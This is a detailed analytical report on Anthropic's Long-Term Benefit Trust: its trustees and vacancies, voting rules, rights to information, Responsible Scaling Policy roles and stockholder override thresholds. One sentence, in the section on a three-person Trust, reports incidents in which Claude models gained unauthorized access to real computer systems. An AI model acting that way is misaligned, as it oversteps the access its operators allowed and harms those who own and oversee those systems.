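Since October 2026, the trustee with relevant technical experience has been Stubbs, who has spent his career in experimental physics. He worked on the team that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he was the first project scientist of Chile's Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which had a different name at the time. He belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology.

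Stubbs has valuable experience for an overseer. He has handled large, messy data sets and found a result that most of his field did not expect. According to Kahn, he has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can answer the same question differently each time. That work prepares him well to ask how much a single safety test proves. He has not worked on alignment or on testing models for dangerous abilities, so he fills only part of the gap that Christiano left.

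Stubbs also has some ties to Anthropic, which The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) describes. As senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped secure access to Claude and other models for its members. The faculty announced his departure from that role on 1 October, less than three weeks before he became a trustee. His successor as adviser had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

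Stubbs remains on the faculty's generative AI committee. If the committee advises on which AI products to buy, he should stay out of decisions about Anthropic's products. He also has a more distant tie to Cuéllar, who is now an Anthropic executive and a member of the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body. An established professor has little to fear from a single member of that body, and nothing suggests either tie has affected Stubbs's judgment. But a check limited to financial interests would miss both ties, because he owns no Anthropic shares.

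### Good governance or AI safety?

Mowshowitz wrote after the S-1 appeared that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In other words, its members know how to run and supervise institutions but aren't specialists in AI safety. He made the remark while predicting that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

The prediction makes the criticism more serious because several founders have technical knowledge of AI safety. Olah, for example, leads research into what happens inside AI systems, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. If the founders left, the Trust's relative power would grow just as Anthropic's leadership lost that knowledge.

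The reasons given for recent appointments support Mowshowitz's reading. Anthropic linked Fontaine's appointment to national security, Cuéllar's to law and geopolitics, and Bernanke's to jobs and the economy. When Stubbs joined, Daniela Amodei spoke of AI transforming how scientists work. Each explanation concerns a part of society that AI will change rather than the risk that a model might escape its developers' control or help someone build a weapon, although Fontaine's field covers threats from hostile states.

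Anthropic has defended the Trust's broad membership by arguing that transformative AI will affect more than technology or business. A stronger defense is that the trustees' job is to choose directors, which requires judging who will read the documents, notice an evasive answer and hold firm under pressure. Hospital trustees can appoint a good chief executive without knowing how to perform surgery. The Trust can hire someone to help with technical questions, provided it has the money and the right to do so.

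A lone specialist could also have too much influence, because four generalists would tend to defer to the one colleague who understood the tests, and the Trust would then adopt that person's mistakes. Some of the failures that matter most at a company are institutional. For example, managers may play down bad news, or a board may wait too long because acting would be expensive. Bernanke has more experience with such failures than almost any alignment researcher. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) calls him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. His fame could also be useful, because the public would notice if he resigned in protest.

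The defense is convincing for most of the Trust's work, but it relies too much on hired advice. Trustees have to know when to ask for advice and whom to believe when advisers disagree. US companies can hire accountants, yet they must still disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. The directors the Trust has elected don't come from AI safety either, so the trustees could be relying on nonspecialist directors who in turn rely on Anthropic's managers to explain the risks.

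The Trust's five seats leave room for both governance and AI safety expertise. One seat was still open after Stubbs joined, and the trustees could answer much of the criticism by appointing a safety researcher with no close ties to the founders.

### How long seats have stayed empty

The Trust had five trustees for about 3 of the 38 months to November 2026, four for 13 months, and three for 22. If the founding group took office as early as May 2023 and Matheny stayed until April 2024, all five seats were filled for 11 of 42 months. Even then, at least one seat was empty for about three-quarters of the Trust's existence.

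The next table assigns each new trustee to the seat that had been vacant longest. Bahl and Robinson left together, so the order of their two seats is arbitrary.

| Seat left by | Vacant from | Next trustee | Months vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | December 2023 | Fontaine | 18 |
| Christiano | April 2024 | Cuéllar | 21 |
| Bahl | January 2026 | Bernanke | 6 |
| Robinson | January 2026 | Stubbs | 9 |
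| Cuéllar | August 2026 | None announced | 3 by the listing |

These vacancies add up to 57 of a possible 190 months (five seats for 38 months each), or 30%. The first two seats were empty for longer than a trustee's one-year term.

The trustees have become quicker at finding replacements, and filled both of the seats vacated in January 2026 within nine months. But new departures have repeatedly offset these appointments. Bernanke's appointment in July 2026 brought the number of trustees to four, and Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic planned to add a fifth. Cuéllar left less than a month later, leaving three.

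### Why trustees left

Matheny and Christiano left because of possible conflicts of interest, as members of an independent body should. RAND publishes research on AI policy, so Matheny could have been helping to shape rules for a company he oversaw. The AI Safety Institute was set up to test AI companies' models, and Christiano could hardly have assessed Anthropic's models for the government while helping to choose the company's directors. Replacing each of them took a year and a half or more, a delay that conflict rules don't explain.

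Cuéllar's departure is harder to classify. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that he had stepped down from the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He was right to leave, since he could not have overseen the company while working for it, but he went straight from supervising Anthropic's leaders to being one of them. He answers to Daniela Amodei, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

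A trustee who hopes for a job at the company may avoid annoying the people who could offer it. When Cuéllar joined the Trust in January, he planned to return to Stanford that July to run a research center and a scholarship program, so his plans probably changed while he was a trustee. He was one of three trustees in office when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April. It is not publicly known when he and Anthropic began discussing the job, or whether he stepped back from Trust business once they had.

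There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar. A waiting period, which Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for supervisors of AI companies, would remove the doubt. US rules similarly bar an accounting firm, in general, from auditing a company if a member of its audit team became that company's finance chief within the past year. Anthropic has not announced any such rule for trustees. In its statement, it said only that the Trust would choose Cuéllar's successor "under its normal process".

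Anthropic said Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026 because they had "concluded their terms". They may have chosen to go, the other trustees may not have renewed them, or everyone may have agreed on a rotation. The dates don't show which explanation is right. One-year terms starting in either May or September 2023 would not normally end in January, so the terms may have run on a different calendar, or the two may have stayed on after their terms expired. Both praised Anthropic's leadership as they left, which makes an angry dispute less likely, although people who leave a prestigious post after a disagreement often offer similar praise.

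Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar were the three trustees with the most experience of AI policy or AI safety, and all of them left within about seven months. Governments and AI companies want to hire the same people, and jobs there usually conflict with a seat on the Trust. If the trustees recruit another AI specialist, they should probably expect that person to leave early too, and have a successor in mind.

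### Running the Trust with three people

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. The Trust's quorum and voting rules would be in its Trust Agreement, which was still not public in early October 2026. Trust law generally lets a majority act when there are three or more trustees, but the agreement can set a different rule. The table compares two possibilities, assuming every trustee in office votes.

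| Trustees in office | Votes needed, if a majority of those in office is enough | Votes needed, if it takes a majority of all five seats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3, so all must agree |
| 2 | 2, so both must agree | The Trust cannot act |

Under the first rule, two people could have chosen a director of Anthropic during the 22 months when the Trust had three members. Under the second, all three would have had to vote in favor, so a vote would have failed if a conflict of interest kept one of them from taking part. One more resignation would then have left the Trust unable to act, perhaps even to elect replacements, unless the agreement made an exception or a court intervened. The administrative trustee in Delaware presumably couldn't have helped, since Morley and colleagues describe its powers as narrow.

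Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, the three directors whom Anthropic credits the Trust with appointing, joined the board when the Trust had only three trustees. The trustees may well have been unanimous each time, but the Trust has never used its main power, appointing directors, with as many trustees as its designers thought appropriate.

Vacancies also increase the work for the remaining trustees. If the total stays the same, going from five trustees to three raises each person's share by two-thirds. Between August and October 2026, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke had to find two more trustees and a director. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had recently reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Shah and Fontaine also each had a full-time job running another organization.

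The director's seat, which Kreps had left in May, was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The post says that Anthropic's charter, as amended that September, gave the Trust four of the seven board seats. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held the other three, so loops inferred that the Trust had elected Chris Liddell.

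Under that charter, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. This replaced the usual rule that a tied proposal fails. With Kreps's seat empty, the board had six directors. If the three elected by the Trust had wanted to delay a model release and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in management's favor. He presumably could not have used the tie-break to save his own job. While this rule applied, the trustees gave the chief executive more power by leaving the seat empty, although they were supposed to help oversee him. It is unconfirmed whether the charter adopted for the stock market listing kept the rule.

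Turnover has also left most trustees with little first-hand knowledge of the Trust's past. At the time of the listing, Shah had served for more than three years, Fontaine for 17 months, Bernanke for four months and Stubbs for one month. Only Shah had taken part in electing Hastings, the board's lead independent director. In a dispute over what Anthropic's managers had told the Trust in 2024, the newer trustees would have to rely on Shah, any records the Trust had kept, or the managers themselves.

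## What can the Trust find out, and what resources does it have?

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, and the company has limited grounds for refusing. The charter also entitles them to advance notice of certain major company actions. But most of what they are known to receive about the risks of particular models comes under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy on managing severe risks, which the company can rewrite. Nothing on the public record shows that the trustees have their own budget, staff or advisers.

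### What the trustees are entitled to

| Entitlement | Source | Who receives it | Can the Trust enforce it? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of certain major company actions | Charter | Trust | Yes, in court | Whoever can amend the Trust's charter rights |
| Information and resources on request | Contract with Anthropic | Trust | Yes, with exceptions | Not Anthropic alone, by the 2023 account |
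| Inspection of some company records | Delaware law | Trust, as a stockholder | Yes, for a proper purpose | Delaware's legislature |
| Approval of some reports on model risk | Responsible Scaling Policy | Board and Trust | Probably not | Anthropic's board |
| External review of risk reports | Responsible Scaling Policy | Trust can request it | Probably not | Anthropic's board |
| Regular briefings | Responsible Scaling Policy | Trust | Probably not | Anthropic's board |
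| Consultation on changes to the policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, confirmed up to version 2.2 | Trust gives its views, board decides | Probably not | Anthropic's board |
| Access to staff | No separate right known | – | Only through the contract, if at all | – |
| Staff concerns | Company procedures and California law | Officers and directors | No known right | Anthropic and California's legislature |

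On the cover page of the S-1, Anthropic mentions no right to information.

The trustees' entitlements under the Responsible Scaling Policy are weaker than the others because a company's policy is not normally a contract. If Anthropic skipped a briefing, the trustees probably couldn't sue over the policy, though they could request the same material under their contract. They could also replace Class T directors who had tolerated the breach. Investors might have a claim if Anthropic misled them about following the policy, but such a claim would not get the trustees their briefing.

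### Notice of major company actions

Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust is entitled to advance notice of actions that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business". That presumably includes a merger, but probably not the release of a new model, even a dangerous one, because releasing models is Anthropic's ordinary business.

Under one of these rights, according to the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock that carried at least half of the total votes. This rule applied from July 2024. Notice given on a Friday would have left the trustees three working days, and Anthropic could have transferred 49% of the votes without triggering the rule. The post's author would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but did not know what that would cost the company.

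It is unconfirmed whether the charter adopted for the stock market listing kept this right. If the right was still in force just before the listing and covered newly issued shares, it would probably have applied to the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Either way, the trustees had more than five days' warning, because Anthropic described the share in the S-1 more than three weeks before trading began.

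### Asking for information

The trustees' broadest right comes from a separate agreement with Anthropic. Morley and colleagues write that this agreement lets trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. The company can withhold material for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential customer information. It can also refuse a request whose expense or effort is "clearly unreasonable" and "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust.

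This wording favors the trustees. If a request would take a week of engineers' time and its benefit was debatable, Anthropic would have trouble showing that the cost manifestly exceeded the benefit. Customer confidentiality might justify removing names from a safety report, but not withholding the whole report. But the lawyers give these grounds as examples, and the agreement may contain others. No deadline for Anthropic's reply is known, and a slow reply could be as damaging as a refusal.

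The agreement should be hard for Anthropic to weaken on its own, because it appears to have the same amendment procedures as the charter, which require either the trustees' consent or a large enough vote of stockholders.

The bigger problem is that trustees have to know what to ask for. A trustee who has never heard of a failed safety test won't request its results. Trustees could reduce this problem with a standing request, such as one for every written objection to a planned release. It is not publicly known whether they have made one.

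### The Trust in the Responsible Scaling Policy

The policy partly fills this gap by requiring Anthropic to send the trustees some material without being asked. Anthropic has changed the trustees' role several times.

| Version | In force from | Known role of the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Consulted before the board approves changes to the policy |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Consulted on changes; receives reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release |
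| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Must approve certain Risk Reports, together with the board |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No change known; Anthropic called its edits minor |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Can request external review and approve the reviewers; receives regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change known |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No change known |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. While it was in force, the trustees received two kinds of report before the company released a model. A Capability Report assessed whether the model had dangerous abilities, and a Safeguards Report assessed the protections against them. The trustees could object, but the policy did not require their agreement.

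Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the earlier pledge to pause development and introduced Risk Reports, which include Anthropic's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes a new role for the Trust, which must approve a Risk Report, along with the board, if the decision to proceed relies partly on a marginal risk assessment.

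Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose an attacker using other companies' models has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and Anthropic's new model would raise that to 11%. Most people would find an 11% risk intolerable, but the marginal risk is only one percentage point. A company could use this reasoning to justify releasing a model that is dangerous in absolute terms. If several companies did the same, the total risk could keep rising while each claimed to have added very little.

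Requiring the trustees' approval here makes sense, because a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to argue from marginal risk. The requirement is also the closest the trustees come to a direct say over releases. But it applies only if the decision relies on marginal risk, so managers could try to avoid the trustees by justifying the release in other terms. According to GovAI, the trustees approve the report, which may not be the same as approving the release. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic would have to hold back a model if they refused.

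Version 3.0 also provided for review by an independent third party, but only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had "significantly redacted" the report. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar, and Anthropic itself judged whether the second was met.

Two months later, version 3.2 reduced that control. According to its changelog, the Trust can now request external review of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trustees can therefore reject a reviewer who seems too close to management. The word "request" leaves open whether the company must agree to a review. Version 3.2 also "formalizes" a requirement to brief the Trust regularly, which suggests some briefings were already taking place.

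The later versions are less clear. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26* (2026), a trade blog brief, reports changes to safety thresholds and to the rules for updating risk assessments between regular reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same section headings on governance and external review as version 3.0. The powers added in April may well have survived, but matching headings don't prove it. It is also unconfirmed whether trustees still receive a report before each release, as they did under version 2.2, and whether the board must still consult them about policy changes.

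Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision has advantages in a fast-moving field, and the April changes helped the Trust, but the board can remove such powers soon after adding them. The person who led work on version 3.0 accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", and treats that impression as mistaken. The Trust's entitlements would be more secure if Anthropic copied them into its contract with the trustees.

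### Directors can inspect records; trustees mostly have to ask

Directors of a Delaware company have a much stronger legal right to information than trustees do. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's job. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. A Class T director who wanted to see the test results behind a release decision would have a strong case.

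As a stockholder, the Trust has a weaker right to inspect records under the same section. Stockholders must give a proper purpose and describe the records they want, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed what they can usually obtain. The records still available include the charter, recent minutes of stockholder meetings, board minutes and materials given to the board. They generally do not include managers' emails or test results that never reached the directors.

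A stockholder's purpose must also relate to its interest as a stockholder. The Trust's share has no economic rights, so its main interest is in choosing directors. Checking how a Class T director handled a safety dispute should therefore qualify, although no court is known to have decided this for a body like the Trust.

Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. These statements are useful for judging a company's general direction, but they come too rarely to inform a decision about a model.

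As directors, members of the board's safety and risk committee can ask for records and question managers in person. It is unconfirmed whether the committee has to report to the trustees.

### Can Class T directors tell the trustees?

Directors must normally keep the company's confidential information to themselves, but Delaware courts make an exception for some directors chosen by a particular stockholder. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery said that when a director is understood to act as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director.

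The exception has limits. In a 2024 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the same court would not let the investor Carl Icahn use privileged material that had reached him from a director. Icahn had nominated the director, but Illumina's stockholders as a whole had elected him. The Trust is in a stronger position than Icahn because its vote alone elects a Class T director. Its claim to information from the seventh director would be weaker if a board committee must also consent to that appointment.

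Class T directors can therefore probably share confidential information with the trustees, unless a contract or company policy forbids it. Anthropic could object that these directors exercise independent judgment and don't represent the Trust. It could object more strongly to sharing legal advice, because the company might then lose its right to keep that advice out of court. Any agreement between Anthropic and the Trust on these points would matter more than the general rule, but its terms are not public.

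Permission to share information with the trustees does not oblige a director to share it. A Class T director who supported a controversial release might see no reason to tell the trustees that several researchers had objected. The trustees would then depend on the director for the information they needed to judge that director.

### Securities law after the listing

Anthropic's stock market listing makes some of this information more sensitive. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. News of a delay to its next model or a failed safety test could move the share price. Information that a reasonable investor would consider important is "material" under US law, and people who owe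 the company a duty of confidentiality generally can't trade on it before it becomes public.

Regulation FD, the federal rule on selective disclosure, also bars public companies and their senior officials, including directors, from privately giving material information to market professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, or to stockholders who are likely to trade on it. The rule does not cover disclosures to people who have expressly agreed to keep the information confidential.

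None of this prevents Anthropic or its directors from briefing the trustees. The trustees are not supposed to hold Anthropic shares, and they cannot sell the Trust's share. A written confidentiality agreement would remove most of the remaining doubt. Securities law would be a weak excuse for managers to tell the trustees nothing.

Insider trading law has more effect on what trustees do with information once they have it. A trustee who passed material information to a friend who traded on it could face prosecution. Trustees who wanted a second opinion on a safety report from an outside expert would first need the expert to sign a confidentiality agreement. A trustee who also advised an investment firm would have to keep the two roles strictly separate. A trustee's confidentiality agreement would probably forbid warning the public about a model, though insider trading law does not.

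### Concerns from staff

Employees often know about a problem before directors do. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer could go to members of the board. The policy did not describe a way for staff to report directly to the trustees.

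California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to have an anonymous reporting process for employees who work on the most serious risks. Developers must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Class T directors should therefore see these reports, but the law gives trustees no right to them.

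Anthropic could easily give employees a direct route to the trustees by telling them that speaking to a trustee about a safety concern would never count as a breach of confidentiality. Employees may already be able to contact trustees informally, but without a rule protecting them, they would be risking their jobs.

### Money, staff and advisers

There is no public record of a budget for the Trust beyond the fee that Anthropic pays the trustees, or of any staff, outside lawyers or technical advisers working for it. The trustees may still have all of these.

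Trustees can ordinarily use a trust's property to pay for professional help. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's only known property is its Class T share, which brings in no money. Unless the Trust also has an undisclosed cash fund, Anthropic, an outside donor or the trustees themselves must pay for any help.

The 2023 agreement offers a partial solution because it covers resources as well as information, and those resources could include money for a lawyer or an engineer's time. But the trustees must ask the company they oversee, which can refuse a clearly excessive expense. An audit committee, by contrast, decides how much to pay its advisers.

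Independent lawyers matter most in a dispute over information. If Anthropic refused a request, the trustees would need advice about whether the refusal was lawful. They could not comfortably ask Wilson Sonsini, Anthropic's outside counsel, so they would need their own law firm. Anthropic would probably be paying for that firm's work against it. A fund set aside in advance would avoid this problem.

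Critics have proposed giving the Trust full-time staff and having an alignment researcher report to it regularly. Ideally, the Trust would employ this researcher, who would own no Anthropic shares and whom Anthropic could not dismiss. Working inside the company, the researcher could tell trustees who lack technical expertise what to ask for, but colleagues might share less with someone they saw as an informer.

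The main argument against a large staff is that the Trust is a backstop and does not manage the company. In January 2026, Anthropic described the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. Those tasks don't require a department to repeat every safety test. The Trust still needs to know when the directors are failing, though, and even one or two employees would make that easier.

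### How trustees would learn of a disputed release

Suppose on 1 March 2027, Anthropic's managers decide to release a new model on 15 March. Several safety researchers object in writing. The managers do not need the board's approval, and they believe the objections are mistaken.

| How trustees could learn of the dispute | When | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A Class T director tells them | 1 March at the earliest | The director may not know, or may agree with management |
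| Anthropic asks them to approve a Risk Report | Presumably before 15 March | Applies only if the decision relies partly on marginal risk |
| They demand records as a stockholder | Company has until 8 March to respond | They must already suspect something, and may have to go to court |
| They request information under their contract | No known deadline | They must already suspect something |
| Anthropic gives a regular briefing | At the next one | It may come after the release |
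| Staff reports reach directors | 31 March at the latest | The directors must then tell the trustees |
| Anthropic announces the model | 15 March | The announcement may not mention the dispute |

The policy's changelog says that briefings are regular but not how often they take place. If they are quarterly and their dates have nothing to do with release dates, the chance that one falls within this two-week period is about 15%:

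14 days ÷ 91 days ≈ 0.15

With monthly briefings, the chance rises to about 46%. Even then, the managers might describe the release without mentioning the researchers' objections.

The trustees would learn of the objections most quickly from a director. If the board's safety committee hears about them on 1 March and a Class T director calls the trustees that evening, the trustees have two weeks to act. They could use their contract to request the researchers' memo, ask for an external review and warn the other Class T directors. If nobody calls, the trustees might first hear of the release from the news, and of the objections only if someone leaked them.

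Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees would have received reports on the model before the release even if no director had called them. If the current version no longer guarantees this, they have lost their most reliable source of early warning. Anthropic could restore it by sending them every release decision at least ten days in advance, along with any written objections from staff. In this example, the trustees would then have known by 5 March.

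## Who can override, change or abolish the Trust?

Before the stock market listing, stockholders could change the Trust's rights against the trustees' wishes if enough of them voted to do so. Press accounts usually put the required vote at 75% of the voting stock, rising to 85%, but the charter also had a second route that could need far fewer votes. Since the listing, the founders and employees together can probably override the Trust, though the exact votes required are unconfirmed. In both periods, directors elected by the Trust could probably block a charter change if enough of them were in office and opposed it.

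The old rules still applied on the first day of trading. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' Class F share just before the offering closed and to authorize the employees' Class E stock afterward. It expected the offering to close on 20 November 2026, a day after trading began (Anthropic, 2026).

### Why the designers allowed an override

Morley and colleagues describe several ways to amend the Trust's rules. All but one needed the trustees' agreement. The exception was a supermajority vote of stockholders, which could take power from the trustees against their will.

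Anthropic was about to give control of its board to people whom stockholders could not vote out, under an untested design. If the trustees were careless, or refused to fix a serious flaw in the rules, stockholders' only remedy would otherwise have been a lawsuit. The lawyers write that Anthropic saw the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment". The required majority grew as experience with the design accumulated and the stakes rose.

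This is a good reason to let somebody correct the Trust, but it doesn't explain why that should be the stockholders. Anthropic created the Trust because stockholders may gain from decisions that harm the public, and the override lets them respond to any decision they dislike, since the charter sets vote thresholds but doesn't require a reason. Stockholders could use the same vote to replace trustees who had sold their influence to a competitor or trustees who had delayed a profitable but dangerous model.

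### The thresholds in the old charter

The charter in force in mid-2024 called the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold". *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition in full. Stockholders could meet the threshold if three groups each approved in separate votes, or by a pooled vote of all the general voting stock.

| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
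| Separate: voting common stock held by the founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Separate: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Separate: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Pooled: all stock with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Preferred stock is the kind that venture investors usually buy, and Series A was Anthropic's 2021 funding round. The thresholds changed one year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Most rose, but the Series A requirement fell very slightly, to exactly half of that stock.

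Non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own Class T stock did not count under either route. Employees' ordinary voting shares counted only in the pooled vote.

In 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that Amazon and Google, the company's largest investors, owned no voting shares, so their stakes would not count toward a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules. He said the same of holders of Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. Although Amazon and Google could not vote to abolish the Trust, they could still put commercial pressure on Anthropic.

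The division of Anthropic's voting stock was not public at the time, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the two routes worked. Suppose the founders held 20 of 100 votes, employees and other common stockholders 10, Series A investors 20, and later preferred investors 50.

Before November 2025, the separate votes required just over half of each group's stock: just over 10 votes from the founders, 10 from Series A and 25 from the later investors. Just over 45 of the 100 votes could therefore have changed the Trust's rights, fewer than the 75 needed in a pooled vote. From November 2025, the separate votes required 15, 10 and 37.5, or 62.5 in total, and the pooled vote required 85.

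| Group voting together | Could it block both routes before November 2025? | Could it block both from November 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, 20 votes | No, the other 80 could win the pooled vote | Yes |
| Series A investors, 20 votes | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Later preferred investors, 50 votes | Yes | Yes |
| Employees and other common stockholders, 10 votes | No | No |

The founders generally needed more than 25% of all votes to protect the Trust by themselves under the earlier thresholds, and more than 15% under the later ones. The change made it easier for founders and investors to stop each other from overriding the Trust, but it did not help the trustees if both groups wanted to override it.

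Anthropic could also have changed the result by issuing new stock, without giving the Trust five days' notice as long as the stock carried less than half of the total votes. Suppose that one later investor in the example held 28 votes, wanted to protect the Trust, and could at first block both routes. If Anthropic then issued stock with 96 votes to friendlier investors, the new stock would carry 49% of the new total of 196, just under the level that required notice. The original investor's share would fall to 14%, too little to block a pooled vote at either threshold.

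Directors decide whether to issue stock, within limits set by the charter, so a board with a Trust-elected majority could have refused to issue it. Before the Trust had that majority, the notice rule did little to protect it against a series of smaller stock issues.

### Could the Trust's directors have stopped an override?

Changing the Trust's rights in the charter required approval by 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. Two Trust directors could have blocked a change on a full board of five. Two opponents could also block one on a board of seven, where the same rule would require six approvals.

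Delaware law gives the Trust two further protections. Stockholders cannot amend a charter unless the directors first propose the amendment. Under section 242 of the corporation law, an amendment that harms the powers or special rights of one class of stock also generally needs a majority vote of that class. The Trust owned all the Class T stock, so it could apparently have vetoed any amendment that weakened the Trust.

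These protections seem to conflict with a failsafe that works without the trustees' consent. One explanation is that the charter contained terms that let a stockholder vote end or transfer the Class T stock without an amendment. The threshold's name suggests that stockholders could at least approve a transfer, which would take the stock's powers away from the trustees but leave those powers unchanged. Another explanation is that stockholders could use their supermajority to rewrite the Trust Agreement and so change who votes the stock.

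Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the charter and writes the blog AI Lab Watch, read one article to mean that the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust in the meantime. He called this reading "crazy" and set it aside because another article described how to amend the Trust's rights. Delaware's class vote makes the reading seem less strange. It also supports his view that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from the Trust Agreement.

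### Stein-Perlman's criticism

In 2024, before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman's main criticism was that Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had disclosed only that a supermajority could do so, yet it often cited the Trust when explaining how it would put safety ahead of profit. If the threshold were low, or a few friendly holders could reach it, the trustees would keep their powers only until they did something stockholders disliked. Even if stockholders never used the override, it might deter the trustees from acting against stockholders' wishes.

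Publishing a percentage would be easy for Anthropic, so he thought the company had probably not done so because the terms were weak and would look bad. He asked Anthropic to publish the amendment rules and announce any change to them, or at least to let an outside auditor read the Trust Agreement and report on it. He accepted that some other group might reasonably have power over the Trust, and did not argue that the Trust should be as powerful as possible.

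The first part of the argument is stronger than the second. Nobody could judge the override without knowing its size, and Anthropic was asking the public to give it credit for the Trust. But private companies routinely keep even harmless contracts with investors confidential, so keeping the terms secret was weak evidence that they were bad.

The charter partly answered Stein-Perlman's questions by showing which classes of stock counted, that the thresholds were not trivial, and that the board had to approve. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* calls the bar "pretty low" until November 2025 but does not judge the later period, because the result depended on who held each kind of stock. In a later comment, Stein-Perlman wrote that he had tried and failed to work out the holdings from public information, and that he now tentatively considered the thresholds very reasonable. The Trust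 Agreement remained unpublished.

Other readers argued about who might use the override. One doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions if the Trust could stop Anthropic from earning a return. Another replied that investors accept a small chance of losing everything when the likely gains are large. Israel's statement that neither company had a vote supports the reply, since it means both invested without the power to overrule the trustees.

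One commenter worried that an activist investor might buy enough shares to override the Trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell when the price rose. They suggested giving each stockholder votes equal to the square root of their shares, to strengthen employees and other small holders. If one investor owned 8,100 shares and 19 employees owned 100 each, the investor would normally have 81% of the votes. With square roots, the investor would have 90 votes and the employees 190 in total, so the investor's votes would fall to 32% of the total.

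The investor could get around this by dividing the 8,100 shares among 81 companies. Each company would have 10 votes, for a total of 810, and the investor would be back at 81%. The commenter's idea that an override should need the consent of many independent people is easier to defend than the formula. Anthropic's Class E stock, which gives some votes to employees without tying those votes to public shareholdings, may serve a similar purpose.

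### The trustees can give power away

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking stockholders to approve the founders' new voting power. By Morley and colleagues' account, the trustees and directors could by then no longer change the Trust's rules without stockholder approval. Any change affecting the Trust therefore required a stockholder vote.

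There is no public sign that stockholders overrode the trustees to adopt the new structure, so the trustees, of whom there were only three at the time, probably agreed to any changes in their own rights. If a board committee must now consent to the Trust's choice for the seventh board seat, the trustees may have agreed to share a decision that the Trust would once have made alone. They may have got something in return, such as an entitlement that grows with the size of the board.

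High stockholder thresholds don't protect the Trust when its trustees agree to a weaker position. Anthropic may find it easier to persuade two or three trustees, who see its leaders regularly, than to persuade the holders of 85% of its voting stock. The trustees may have had good reasons for agreeing in 2026, but they have not published them.

### Can founders and employees now overrule the Trust?

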